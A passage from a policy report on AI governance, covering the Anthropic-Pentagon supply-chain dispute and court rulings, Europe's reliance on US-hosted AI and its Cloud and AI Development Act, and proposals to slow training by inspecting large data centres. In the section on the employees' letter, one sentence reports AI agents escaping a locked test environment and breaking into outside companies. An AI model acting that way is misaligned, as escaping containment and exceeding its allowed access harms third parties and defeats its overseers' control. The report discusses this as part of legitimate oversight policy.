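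A refusal can also be accidental. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude would not answer some of its prompts. The agency was using the commercial version, which has tighter restrictions than Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign of malice. But during an epidemic, such a refusal could do as much harm as a deliberate one.

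### Maintenance staff

The people who maintain a cloud can access what runs on it. *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work* (Dudley and Burke, 2025) reported that for nearly a decade Microsoft had used engineers in China to service the Pentagon's cloud systems. People who handle sensitive Pentagon data must be US citizens or permanent residents, so Microsoft worked around the rule by having "digital escorts" in the United States supervise the engineers. Many escorts lacked the expertise to judge what the engineers were doing, and senior Pentagon officials said they had not known about the practice.

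Security experts saw a serious risk because Chinese law gives officials broad powers to collect data. Microsoft promised in July 2025 to stop using engineers in China for this work. In December Trump signed a defence law that bars anyone based in China or another adversarial country from accessing the Pentagon's cloud systems.

The ban depends on where people work, which an employer can check more easily than whom they might be helping. It does not deal with an engineer in Texas who is careless or takes a bribe, or with supervisors who don't understand the work they supervise.

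The same risk affects hosted models. Anthropic's evidence that it could not reach Claude Gov covered only its own access. Engineers at the cloud company may still be able to interrupt the service or copy data from it. To know who could stop a model during an operation, the Pentagon has to consider these engineers as well as the developer.

### The California ruling

Lin suspended the Pentagon's measures in March 2026 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. Section 3252 defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin interpreted this to mean hidden acts, such as planting malicious code. A supplier that openly insists on its contract terms does not fit that description.

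The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. It had to consider less drastic measures first, but its records contained no evidence that it had. Its regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written one instead, while he was negotiating with the company.

The government's explanation changed during the case. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he mentioned only the risk from new versions. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Its remaining reason was distrust of Anthropic, based partly on the company's criticism in the press.

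Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. Lin's evidence included an email that Michael sent Amodei the day after the formal designation, saying that they were "very close" to a deal, and the government's continuing work with Anthropic on its Mythos model. It is hard to see why officials would negotiate or keep working with the company if they thought it might sabotage military systems.

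The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California did not require the Pentagon to keep buying Claude. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier. The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

### The appeals ruling of 25 September

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court saw a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company and did not want to manage the military's AI purchases during a war.

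On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the main parts of the opinion, which Judge Gregory Katsas wrote and Judge Neomi Rao joined. Under the 2018 law, a supply-chain risk exists if anyone, adversary or not, could "manipulate" how a product is built or run and so stop it from working.

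In the majority's view, Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains a new version, because training shapes what the model will and won't do. Good intentions make no difference, since the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic's lack of a remote off switch did not change the majority's conclusion, because the Pentagon cannot rely on systems "trapped in amber" and will need newer models, each of which Anthropic will influence.

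The judges also accepted that Hegseth could exclude Claude completely rather than examine every use of it by every major contractor, which would have been slow and uncertain. They found that the lack of advance notice had done no harm, because Anthropic later received the Pentagon's evidence, responded to it and lost. On free speech, they held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

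According to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026), the government had told the court that the California ruling did not decide this case because the two laws differ. The majority agreed and had "no quarrel" with Lin's interpretation of the narrower law.

The courts disagree about why the Pentagon acted, and its motives were probably mixed. Hegseth tied his threat to the contract term, which supports the appeals court's account. But Michael wrote in his assessment that the risk had grown because Anthropic was becoming "increasingly hostile" in the press, which supports Lin's.

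Michael had also cited an incident in which an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Press reports linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic called the incident a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation. The government has not identified any attempt by Anthropic to stop that use.

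### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded that "manipulate" in the 2018 law must mean deliberate, deceptive acts because it appears in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". In her view, it did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk being called a threat to national security.

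The majority is right that a developer influences every new version of its model, but since all developers do this, it can't explain why the Pentagon designated only Anthropic. Anthropic stood out because it refused the contract term. The government's best answer is that a company with declared limits is more likely to train them into its next model, or to add others. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, made a similar point at the hearing in May, warning of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). That risk is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a weaker reason to put an open disagreement in the same legal category as sabotage.

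On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. Anthropic also argued that the Pentagon had not given the advance notice that Congress requires.

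The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. The full court had reversed pro-executive rulings by smaller panels in three major cases since 2018.

The designation under the 2018 law stands for now. The appeals court upheld only the exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain, but cautious contractors may find it simpler to drop Claude altogether than to prove that they never use it in military work. The law firm Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

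### Should companies set limits for governments?

The case for such limits is strongest where the law gives little protection to the people affected. Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank cannot vote in Israeli elections and had no contract with Microsoft. The company's terms of use were one of the few rules that someone outside the Israeli government could enforce on their behalf. Limits can also be useful when technology changes faster than the law, because a promise to use AI only lawfully offers little protection against a kind of surveillance that lawmakers have not yet considered.

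Developers also know how their models fail. Amodei based Anthropic's position on autonomous warfare partly on the company's own testing, and a customer would want a supplier to disclose such findings. But a warning about reliability is different from a permanent ban, because under a ban Anthropic would still have a contractual right to refuse even if the Pentagon tested a later model and decided it was good enough.

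The main argument against private limits is that governments answer to voters, legislatures and courts for how they use force, while companies answer mostly to their owners. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Joel Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders then can't be sure what their tools will do. Thayer had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon in the appeals case.

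Companies also write, interpret and change these rules themselves. Microsoft chose the law firm that investigated its customer and then decided what to disconnect. Anthropic dropped most of its military restrictions during the negotiations.

A fixed rule that both sides accept in advance is easier to defend than exceptions granted case by case, because officers can plan around it. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic had proposed that the Pentagon call the company in real time if it needed an exception. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but it would have left a private company to decide during an operation whether to allow the exception.

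A provider's limits have less effect when the customer has other suppliers. Unit 8200 reportedly planned to move its recordings to Amazon. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In both cases the company had more control over its own involvement than over the government's conduct. If only one company could supply a suitable model, its refusal would come much closer to a veto, and the case for letting public authorities set the terms would be stronger.

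Concentration among customers also affects whether providers can limit service. The federal government is a very large buyer and can influence what its contractors buy. Anthropic presented evidence in California that restoring the Pentagon's measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Few companies could risk that much over a contract term, so a government that can impose such losses can discourage limits without outlawing them.

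The least risky arrangement is for companies to publish their limits before signing a contract, and for governments that reject those limits to buy elsewhere. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer argued in the appeals court that the Pentagon could have declined to buy Claude. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. Since replacing a model takes months, contracts should also specify how long the supplier must keep the service running after a dispute. Hegseth himself wanted Anthropic to continue for up to six months.

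Congress could settle much of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon by deciding which kinds of AI surveillance and autonomous weapons are lawful. If it banned the two uses Anthropic objected to, the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" clause would exclude them, whichever company supplied the model.

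## Europe's reliance on AI hosted abroad and its Cloud and AI Development Act

The Pentagon could put pressure on Anthropic because the company is American and does business with the US government. European governments have less influence over the developers and cloud companies their economies depend on, because most of these are American. When the US Commerce Department restricted two Claude models on 12 June 2026, European users lost access, and their governments had no say in the decision. Nine days earlier, the European Commission had proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act to reduce this dependence.

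### Where the chips are

Governments can most easily enforce their rules on machines in their own territory. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins therefore examined which countries have AI chips that any customer can rent. In October 2023 they searched the websites and customer interfaces of six large cloud companies: Amazon, Microsoft, Google, and China's Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. They listed every "cloud region", a cluster of linked data centres near a city, and the Nvidia AI chips customers could use there.

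Lehdonvirta and colleagues found 187 cloud regions in 39 countries, counting Hong Kong separately from China. Only 101 of the regions, in 30 countries, offered AI chips. China had 27 of these, the United States 22, and all other countries together 52. They then grouped countries by the best chip on offer.

| Group | Countries | Best chip on offer | What a government could control at home |
|---|---|---|---|
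| Compute North | 17, including the United States, China, Japan, France and Germany | A100 (2020) or H100 (2023), suited to training | Training and use of models |
| Compute South | 13, including Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa | V100 (2017), better suited to running finished models | Mainly the use of models |
| Compute Desert | All others | None | Neither, at least through these companies' chips |

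A government in the Compute North could, for example, require an audit of a developer's training data before a local data centre starts training the model. A government in the Compute South could decide which trained models may run on local machines. People in the Compute Desert rely on AI trained and run in other countries.

There were large inequalities within the top group. The H100, the most powerful chip in the census, was available in eight American regions and one Dutch region. The study's figures for individual EU countries add up to nine regions with AI chips, in six countries. Its EU total of 11 appears to include Switzerland and Turkey. Belgium, Poland and Spain had cloud regions, but none with AI chips.

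The census's main weakness is that it counts regions, not chips. A region with a few hundred chips counts as much as one with tens of thousands, and cloud companies keep the numbers confidential. The experts whom Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed generally agreed that American regions had more chips of each type, so the real gap was probably wider than the census suggests. The census also left out Google's own AI chips, companies' private clusters and public supercomputers. Finland, for example, had no AI chips in the census, but it has LUMI, a European public supercomputer with 11,912 chips from the American company AMD. The data are three years old, so they are better evidence of the general pattern than of what each country has now.

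US export controls explain why China had mostly older chips, but not why Europe did. One expert suggested that few customers train advanced models, so cloud companies gain more from a few very large sites than from spreading chips evenly. Developers can send training work to a distant site with little loss of speed, whereas a voice assistant works better when the chips are near the user. If this is right, training will tend to stay concentrated even when chips become easier to buy.

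### Two legal orders in one building

The location of chips does not determine who controls them. The census did not cover the nationality of the cloud companies, a gap that Lehdonvirta and colleagues acknowledged. In later work, they distinguish between the territory where chips are located, the nationality of the cloud company that runs them, and the maker of the chips. A Microsoft data centre near Amsterdam with Nvidia chips is in the EU, but its operator and chip designer are American. LUMI is on European territory and under European public ownership, but still depends on an American chip designer.

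Suppose a hospital in Rotterdam stores patient records in a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands. EU data protection law governs how Microsoft handles the records, and Dutch authorities can enforce it there. But Microsoft must also obey US law, including the CLOUD Act of 2018, under which US law enforcement agencies can obtain warrants for data that an American company holds, wherever the data centre is. EU law generally does not recognise a foreign order to hand over personal data unless an international agreement supports it. Microsoft could therefore receive a valid American order that EU law forbids it to follow.

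The hospital can reduce this risk by encrypting the records and keeping the key itself, but encryption does not help if the US government orders Microsoft to stop serving the hospital. An EU rule that data must stay in Europe would not help either, because the hospital could lose access to records that remain in Amsterdam.

For hosted models, the nationality of the developer matters as well, as the June order to Anthropic showed.

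### European reactions to the shutdown

Politicians and commentators in Europe had worried for some time about an American "kill switch", the power to turn off technology that Europeans depend on. Leaders of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, met a few days after the order. Euronews' *AI takes centre stage at G7* (2026) reported that US allies arrived unsettled and that the shutdown had strengthened the case for European technological independence. The US and European governments discussed a "trusted partner" scheme for access to the most advanced American models.

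Reiners (2026) argues in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* that the fear is overblown. In his view, officials reacted hastily to a reported security flaw and used export controls because they had no other tool. A US government that wanted to coerce its allies could do so with less damage to its own most profitable companies. The shutdown itself supports this reading, since officials had first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for everyone, and American customers lost them at the same time as Europeans.

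The argument is less reassuring about the future. A hospital that loses access to a model suffers the same harm whether or not anyone intended it, and a government that has used a power once in haste may later use it deliberately.

Reiners therefore wants the United States to guarantee its allies access to American AI. The EU asked for such a guarantee soon after the shutdown. In late June it joined Pax Silica, a US initiative to build an AI supply chain among Western allies. Before joining, it obtained informal assurances that it would not have to copy US export controls, for instance on chipmaking machines made by the Dutch company ASML. Roberto Viola, the Commission's most senior digital policy official, also asked for assurances of future access to advanced American chips and models, but received none.

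Reiners points out that the US government has already accepted the commercial logic behind such a guarantee. In 2025 it relaxed controls on Nvidia's sales to China because it feared Chinese customers would turn to Huawei. European customers also have alternatives, including Chinese models they can download. The EU and Canada have been looking for ways to bargain together and reduce their reliance on American AI.

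A guarantee would cost far less than new data centres, but its value would depend on its terms. A new administration could easily drop an informal promise made by the last one, and any government would probably insist on an exception for urgent security risks. The June order was officially a response to such a risk, so a general promise might not have prevented it. A guarantee would be more useful if it required advance notice, set a deadline for reviewing any restriction, and listed allied hospitals, agencies and companies that would keep access in the meantime. Commerce used such a list to restore American institutions' access to Mythos 5, and a trusted partner scheme could put European institutions on a similar list before the next emergency.

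### Tripling Europe's data centre capacity

The European Commission proposed the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) before the shutdown, which then made it more urgent. The Act responds to Europe's shortage of data centres and its dependence on a few foreign companies for cloud services. European cloud companies' share of their home market fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022 and has not recovered.

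The Commission wants to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity and meet all its needs by 2035. It dates the tripling to 2030 in the financial statement attached to the proposal, but to "the next five-to-seven years" in the introduction, which would mean 2031 to 2033. The articles on data centres contain no target. They make building easier and leave the investment mostly to companies.

Under Article 10, every country where companies are building data centres would have to designate at least one "acceleration zone" within six months of the Act entering into force. The government would carry out the environmental and planning assessments for the whole zone and issue a general permit. A company building there would need further permits only for matters the general permit did not cover, and authorities would have to decide within 12 months of receiving a complete application. Governments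 would have to consider the available power supply when choosing a zone, and prefer previously developed land.

The Act would also support European AI models. The Commission could recognise projects to build advanced models as priorities if at least three countries took part and pooled computing time. The EU would at least match that computing time, using its share of Europe's public supercomputers, if enough capacity was available.

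### Four levels of assurance for public purchasing

The Act's sovereignty rules concern what public bodies may buy. Article 16 creates four "Union assurance levels" for cloud services, based on how well a service protects data and continuity from foreign interference. Each level also requires a service to meet the criteria of all lower levels.

| Level | How a service qualifies | Intended public use | Provider under foreign control |
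|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider assesses itself | Ordinary public services | Article 18 requires no approval of its home country |
| 2 | An independent audit, reviewed every year | Activities important to public order | As for level 1 |
| 3 | As for level 2 | More sensitive activities | The Commission must first approve its home country |
| 4 | As for level 2 | The most critical activities, such as defence | Article 18 offers no route |

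Each EU government would have to decide which of its activities matter to public order and which level they need, within a year of the Act's entry into force and every two years after that. The Commission could overrule a choice it considered too weak. Public bodies could depart from the rules if no suitable service existed, if a similar tender in the past year had attracted no suitable bids, or if the cost was disproportionate. The Commission expects most public services not to need the highest levels. For example, a tax office's public website might need level 1 and a police database might need level 3.

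The conditions for level 3 matter most to American companies. For their services to qualify, the Commission would have to find that the United States had no measures that could force a cloud company to disrupt its service, and none that could impede the supply of "state-of-the-art technologies". It would also have to be satisfied about American access to European data. The US Commerce Department used export control law to order the June shutdown, so the United States seems unlikely to meet these conditions without changing its laws. An American company's promise to resist such orders would not be enough, because the test in Article 18 depends on the country's legal powers.

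Tenders for innovative cloud and AI services would also have to reward contributions to European industry, such as the use of European software or chips, but this criterion could not decide the contract on its own. The Commission suggests a maximum of 15 points out of 120, so a European bidder would still need to be close to its competitors on price and quality.

Recital 10 of the Act, part of the explanatory introduction to the articles, counts on-demand access to a remotely hosted AI system as a cloud service. A ministry buying access to a chatbot would therefore have to check the service's assurance level, as it would for storage. But the recital excludes the AI system itself and the model behind it, so a European cloud company could apparently earn a high assurance level for a service that runs an American model. The assurance would cover the company's machines, staff and ownership, but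 not whether the developer would remain free to keep supplying the model.

### Progress through the legislature

The Act is not yet law. Both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must approve it, and either can demand changes. On 18 November the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still listed it as legislation in progress. By then, members of the Parliament were pressing for less reliance on foreign cloud companies, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers* (2026).

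Even if the Act were agreed quickly, it would take years to change what public bodies use. If it entered into force in July 2027, governments would have until July 2028 to complete their risk assessments. A public body that then had to change provider could take up to another 12 months. National authorities would also need time to recognise services. For levels 2 to 4, an authority would have 60 days to assess the audit, and the other member states would have another 60 days to object. Early buyers may therefore have few recognised services to choose from and need to use the exceptions.

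### Objections from both sides

Critics disagree about whether the Act would help American companies or shut them out. In *The European Parliament Takes a Step From 'AI First' Toward 'People First'*, Cattan (2026) argues that by putting AI first and speeding up data centre development, the Commission has adopted Google's way of thinking and is again "falling into Big Tech's trap". He compares this with Google's earlier "mobile first" strategy, which he says used the open-source Android system to enclose users. He welcomes a report in the European Parliament that challenges the Commission's approach.

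The text gives this criticism some support. The articles on acceleration zones do not require data centres to have European owners, and access to the zones must be non-discriminatory. Amazon and Microsoft have the money to build quickly, so they could be among the main beneficiaries. Three foreign companies hold over 70 per cent of the European cloud market, according to the Commission. If capacity tripled and the new capacity followed the same pattern, they would own about 210 of every 300 units, compared with 70 of every 100 today. The Commission also wants European companies to gain market share by 2035 but, unlike for capacity, sets no figure.

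American companies object to the purchasing rules. Peters (2026) made their case on behalf of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*. Fierce Network's *Sovereignty plays starring role in EU plan to triple data center capacity* reported that CCIA, which large cloud companies support, also called the proposal unworkable. Its members stand to lose public contracts, but the charge of discrimination accurately describes the top levels, where a company's nationality matters however good its security is. The Commission relies on an exception in world trade rules that allows limits on public purchasing to protect public order. That defence is stronger for a police database than for a museum's ticket system, which is one reason the Act keeps the higher levels for sensitive work.

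The warning about fragmentation is weaker, because several EU countries already have or are writing their own definitions of a trustworthy cloud, and a single set of levels would remove some of the differences between them. Governments could still disagree about which level an activity needs, so a company might qualify to host court records in one country but not in another.

Both objections can be right because they concern different parts of the Act. American companies could build more of Europe's data centres while losing some of its most sensitive public contracts.

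More data centres would also affect electricity supplies and the people who live nearby. Cattan thinks the Commission's plans contradict what many Europeans want. The Commission acknowledges the risk of "energy supply stress" and environmental harm. It would have governments study each zone's energy needs and account for them in grid plans. But the general permit does not cover grid connections, so a company could get permission to build within a year and still have to wait for power, or compete for it with factories and new housing.

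Local residents could also find it harder to object, because much of the environmental assessment would cover a whole zone and might take place before anyone knew which company would build there or how much water and power it would use. The Act provides for informing the public, but with the aim of increasing "public acceptance" of the project. Governments could ease this problem by publishing the largest development a zone allows and consulting residents on that basis.

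### What would have kept a model running in June 2026

If the Rotterdam hospital had used Claude Fable 5 to summarise patient records, the effect of the shutdown would have depended mainly on whose model it was.

| Arrangement | In June 2026 | What could still interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 in an American company's European data centre | Off | Not applicable |
| Fable 5 on a European company's machines | Very probably off | Not applicable |
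| Another American developer's hosted model | On | A US order covering that model |
| Downloaded model on an American company's cloud | On | A US order to the cloud company |
| Downloaded model on European-owned machines | On | Local faults and, over time, a lack of new chips |

Local hosting would not have kept Fable 5 available in Europe, because Anthropic withdrew the model from every cloud.

Local ownership would have made the shutdown harder but probably not prevented it. If a Dutch company had run Fable 5 under a contract with Anthropic, the weights would already have been in the Netherlands, and the US government could not have switched off the machines by sending a letter. But the order forbade transfers to foreigners without a licence, so Anthropic would almost certainly have told the Dutch company to stop. A company that wanted Anthropic's next model and needed more American chips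 would have had strong reasons to comply.

The Pentagon's version of Claude runs where Anthropic cannot reach it. A European government could gain more independence by contracting for a similar copy for essential services. The copy would keep working after an order to cut off access, but under rules like those of June, Anthropic would need a licence to deliver it or any newer version.

A downloadable model would have kept running because the US order did not cover it and its developer could not have recalled it anyway. Anthropic's tests of Kimi K2.7 suggest that the loss of quality might have been small for some work. But a model that is good at finding software flaws may still make mistakes in a patient's medication list. Reiners notes that Chinese models are tempting just as European governments are becoming more worried about Chinese technology. Running one on the hospital's own machines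 keeps the records out of China, but does not show whether the model has hidden faults.

The hospital could also have switched to Claude Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the order did not cover. That would have been the easiest solution in June, but it would fail if a future order covered all advanced American models. In that case, only a model from outside the United States, or one the hospital had already downloaded, would still be available. If the hospital ran that model on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud, it would still depend on an American company.

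The Act deals more with hosting and ownership than with the choice of model. Its support for European models could eventually provide alternatives. It would also require governments to consider using more than one cloud provider, but a second provider does not help if both run the same model.

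## Proposals to limit AI training by inspecting the largest data centres

Some of the people who worry most about advanced AI see an advantage in there being so few very large data centres. Many of the best AI chips are in buildings that anyone with satellite images can find, so inspectors could, in theory, watch those buildings and stop a developer from training a dangerous model in secret. Since late 2025, a research institute, a group of AI company employees and Anthropic's chief executive have each proposed ways to slow or stop training, but only the institute's plan depends mainly on inspecting sites.

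### The largest sites

The research group Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centres. It counts neighbouring buildings with the same owner or operator as one site, usually if they are less than 10 km apart. At the end of November 2026, the five largest by "IT power" (the electrical capacity of the computing hardware) were all in the United States.

| Site | Owner | IT power | Compute in H100-equivalents |
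|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Meta Prometheus | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

The ranking of the largest AI data centres changes quickly. In September Colossus 2 was the largest, with an estimated 946 MW. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put New Carlisle first on 6 November, but by the end of the month Colossus 2 was first again. The record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so a law that named particular sites would soon be out of date.

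The five sites together have about 4.9 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the world total at around 20 million in May, which would give them a 24 per cent share, but the total has grown since. A second calculation gives about 13 per cent, because the five have 28 per cent of the power of all the sites Epoch tracks, and Epoch estimates that the tracked sites hold 46 per cent of the world's AI compute. The share is therefore probably between an eighth and a quarter. Inspectors at these five sites could watch some of the largest training runs, but most of the world's AI chips are elsewhere.

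China's known sites are much smaller. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7 per cent of the compute of Colossus 2 in early November.

### Measuring a data centre from outside

Epoch finds data centres by checking news reports, company announcements and building permits, then searching satellite images. An AI data centre looks much like a warehouse, but it has rows of cooling units with large fans, a line of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers found freshly cleared land there and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

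The cooling equipment also shows how much power the computers can use, since nearly all of that electricity turns into heat. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that researchers count the cooling units and their fans, estimate each unit's capacity from the specifications of hundreds of products, and add up the results. At a Google building in Omaha, they saw seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A calculation from the water flow in the building's permit gave almost exactly the same figure.

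Permits provide a separate check. Diesel generators pollute the air, so companies usually have to tell local authorities the number and power of the generators they will install. Cleanview, which also tracks data centres, found that air permits often list the exact turbine models at sites with their own power plants.

Epoch's power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. Larger errors happen when researchers misidentify the equipment. Epoch's researchers mistook one kind of cooler for another at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and first calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* says that Epoch publishes its method but doesn't explain in detail how to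 read the images, which makes the work harder for others to repeat.

Power is also an unreliable guide to compute if the type of chip is unknown. On 6 November, Epoch AI changed its assumptions about the chips at a Huawei site in Wuhu. Its estimate of the site's compute fell from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents, while its estimate of the site's power hardly changed, according to *AI data centers updates*.

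### From megawatts to chips

The method can be tested on Colossus 2 because SpaceX published some figures when it prepared to sell shares. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* reports that the first part of the site had about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 chips, whose servers used about 210 megawatts, or 1.91 kilowatts per chip. Epoch adds 14 per cent for other computing equipment, which brings the figure to 2.18 kilowatts per chip.

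In June 2026 the cooling equipment in the satellite images could support about 850 MW. The conversion is:

850,000 kilowatts ÷ 2.18 kilowatts per chip ≈ 390,000 chips

Each chip does about as much work as 2.5 H100s, so the site would have had nearly a million H100-equivalents. SpaceX's figures add up to at least 440,000 chips, and Epoch believes all of them were in place by then. The outside estimate was therefore about 11 per cent too low.

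That is accurate enough to rank the world's data centres, but not to enforce a limit on training. The 50,000 missing chips would have more compute than the largest data centre of mid-2024, which had about 100,000 H100-equivalents. Satellite images also can't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering prompts. Someone has to go inside the data centre or examine the developer's records to find out.

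### Why compute is easier to govern than software

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gave the standard argument for governing AI through its hardware. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share. Compute differs from them in four ways, and developments since 2024 have affected each one.

Large-scale compute is detectable because it takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. It is easier to detect now than in 2024 because the largest site has grown about fifteenfold.

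Compute is excludable, meaning that the owner of a chip can keep others from using it. Remote access weakens this control, although a US rule of November 2026 restricts some rentals by Chinese companies.

Engineers can measure and report the number of operations used to train a model. That number is now a less reliable measure of what the model can do, because developers use more compute after the initial training run and need fewer operations to get the same results.

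Finally, a few companies dominate the supply chain. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and ASML is the only supplier of the machines TSMC uses for its most advanced work. China has begun to build an alternative. Epoch estimates that Huawei's Horinger site has over 100,000 of the company's own Ascend chips. The United States and its allies can slow Chinese development by withholding chips, but they probably can't stop it, so a worldwide limit on training would need China's agreement.

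Sastry and colleagues disagree among themselves about which policy would be desirable, and they don't recommend a single one. They suggest safeguards, including not regulating small-scale computing and imposing controls in advance only where the risk justifies them.

### The employees' letter

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026. It had 1,134 signatories, all from companies that build advanced models, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

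Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories of the open letter asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case this becomes necessary. They didn't propose a particular limit or inspector. This helps explain the broad support, since people who disagree about when to slow down can still agree to prepare for it. OpenAI endorsed work on such tools in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, but the letter doesn't oblige any company to stop anything.

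### Amodei's plan

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining a law for companies that build the most advanced models. According to the summary in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), a company would have to assess the risks each time it began training such a model or using it internally, and report serious incidents. Government agencies or testers they license would test the model for dangers such as loss of human control and help with biological weapons or cyber attacks. Evaluators with roughly the same access as employees would work inside each company.

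The government could block a model's training or internal use as well as its release. A waiting period would keep a much stronger model from immediately helping to build its successor. According to Lotz (2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period for itself and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

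Amodei's inspectors would examine companies rather than data centres. They could read code and ask engineers about their plans, which would tell them far more than counting a data centre's cooling fans. But because they would work inside known companies, they would not discover a developer that had avoided the system, so the government would still need a way to find large clusters. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He would combine the domestic rules with controls on chip exports and on China's remote use of data centres.

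The plan's prospects are uncertain. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to act on AI, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto new regulation.

### The draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants to halt development for much longer, possibly decades. It expects superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, to cause human extinction if developers build it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent this.

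Under the proposed treaty, countries would have to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university lab might own that many. Developers would need approval for any training run above 10²² FLOP, and the treaty would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk. Training OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss-120b took about five times as much compute as the ban would allow. People could keep using existing models.

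An international technical body would run the inspections. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that, for an approved run, the body would receive the code, the data and an estimate of the operations, and that American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree. The body could then check the model at intervals and pause the run.

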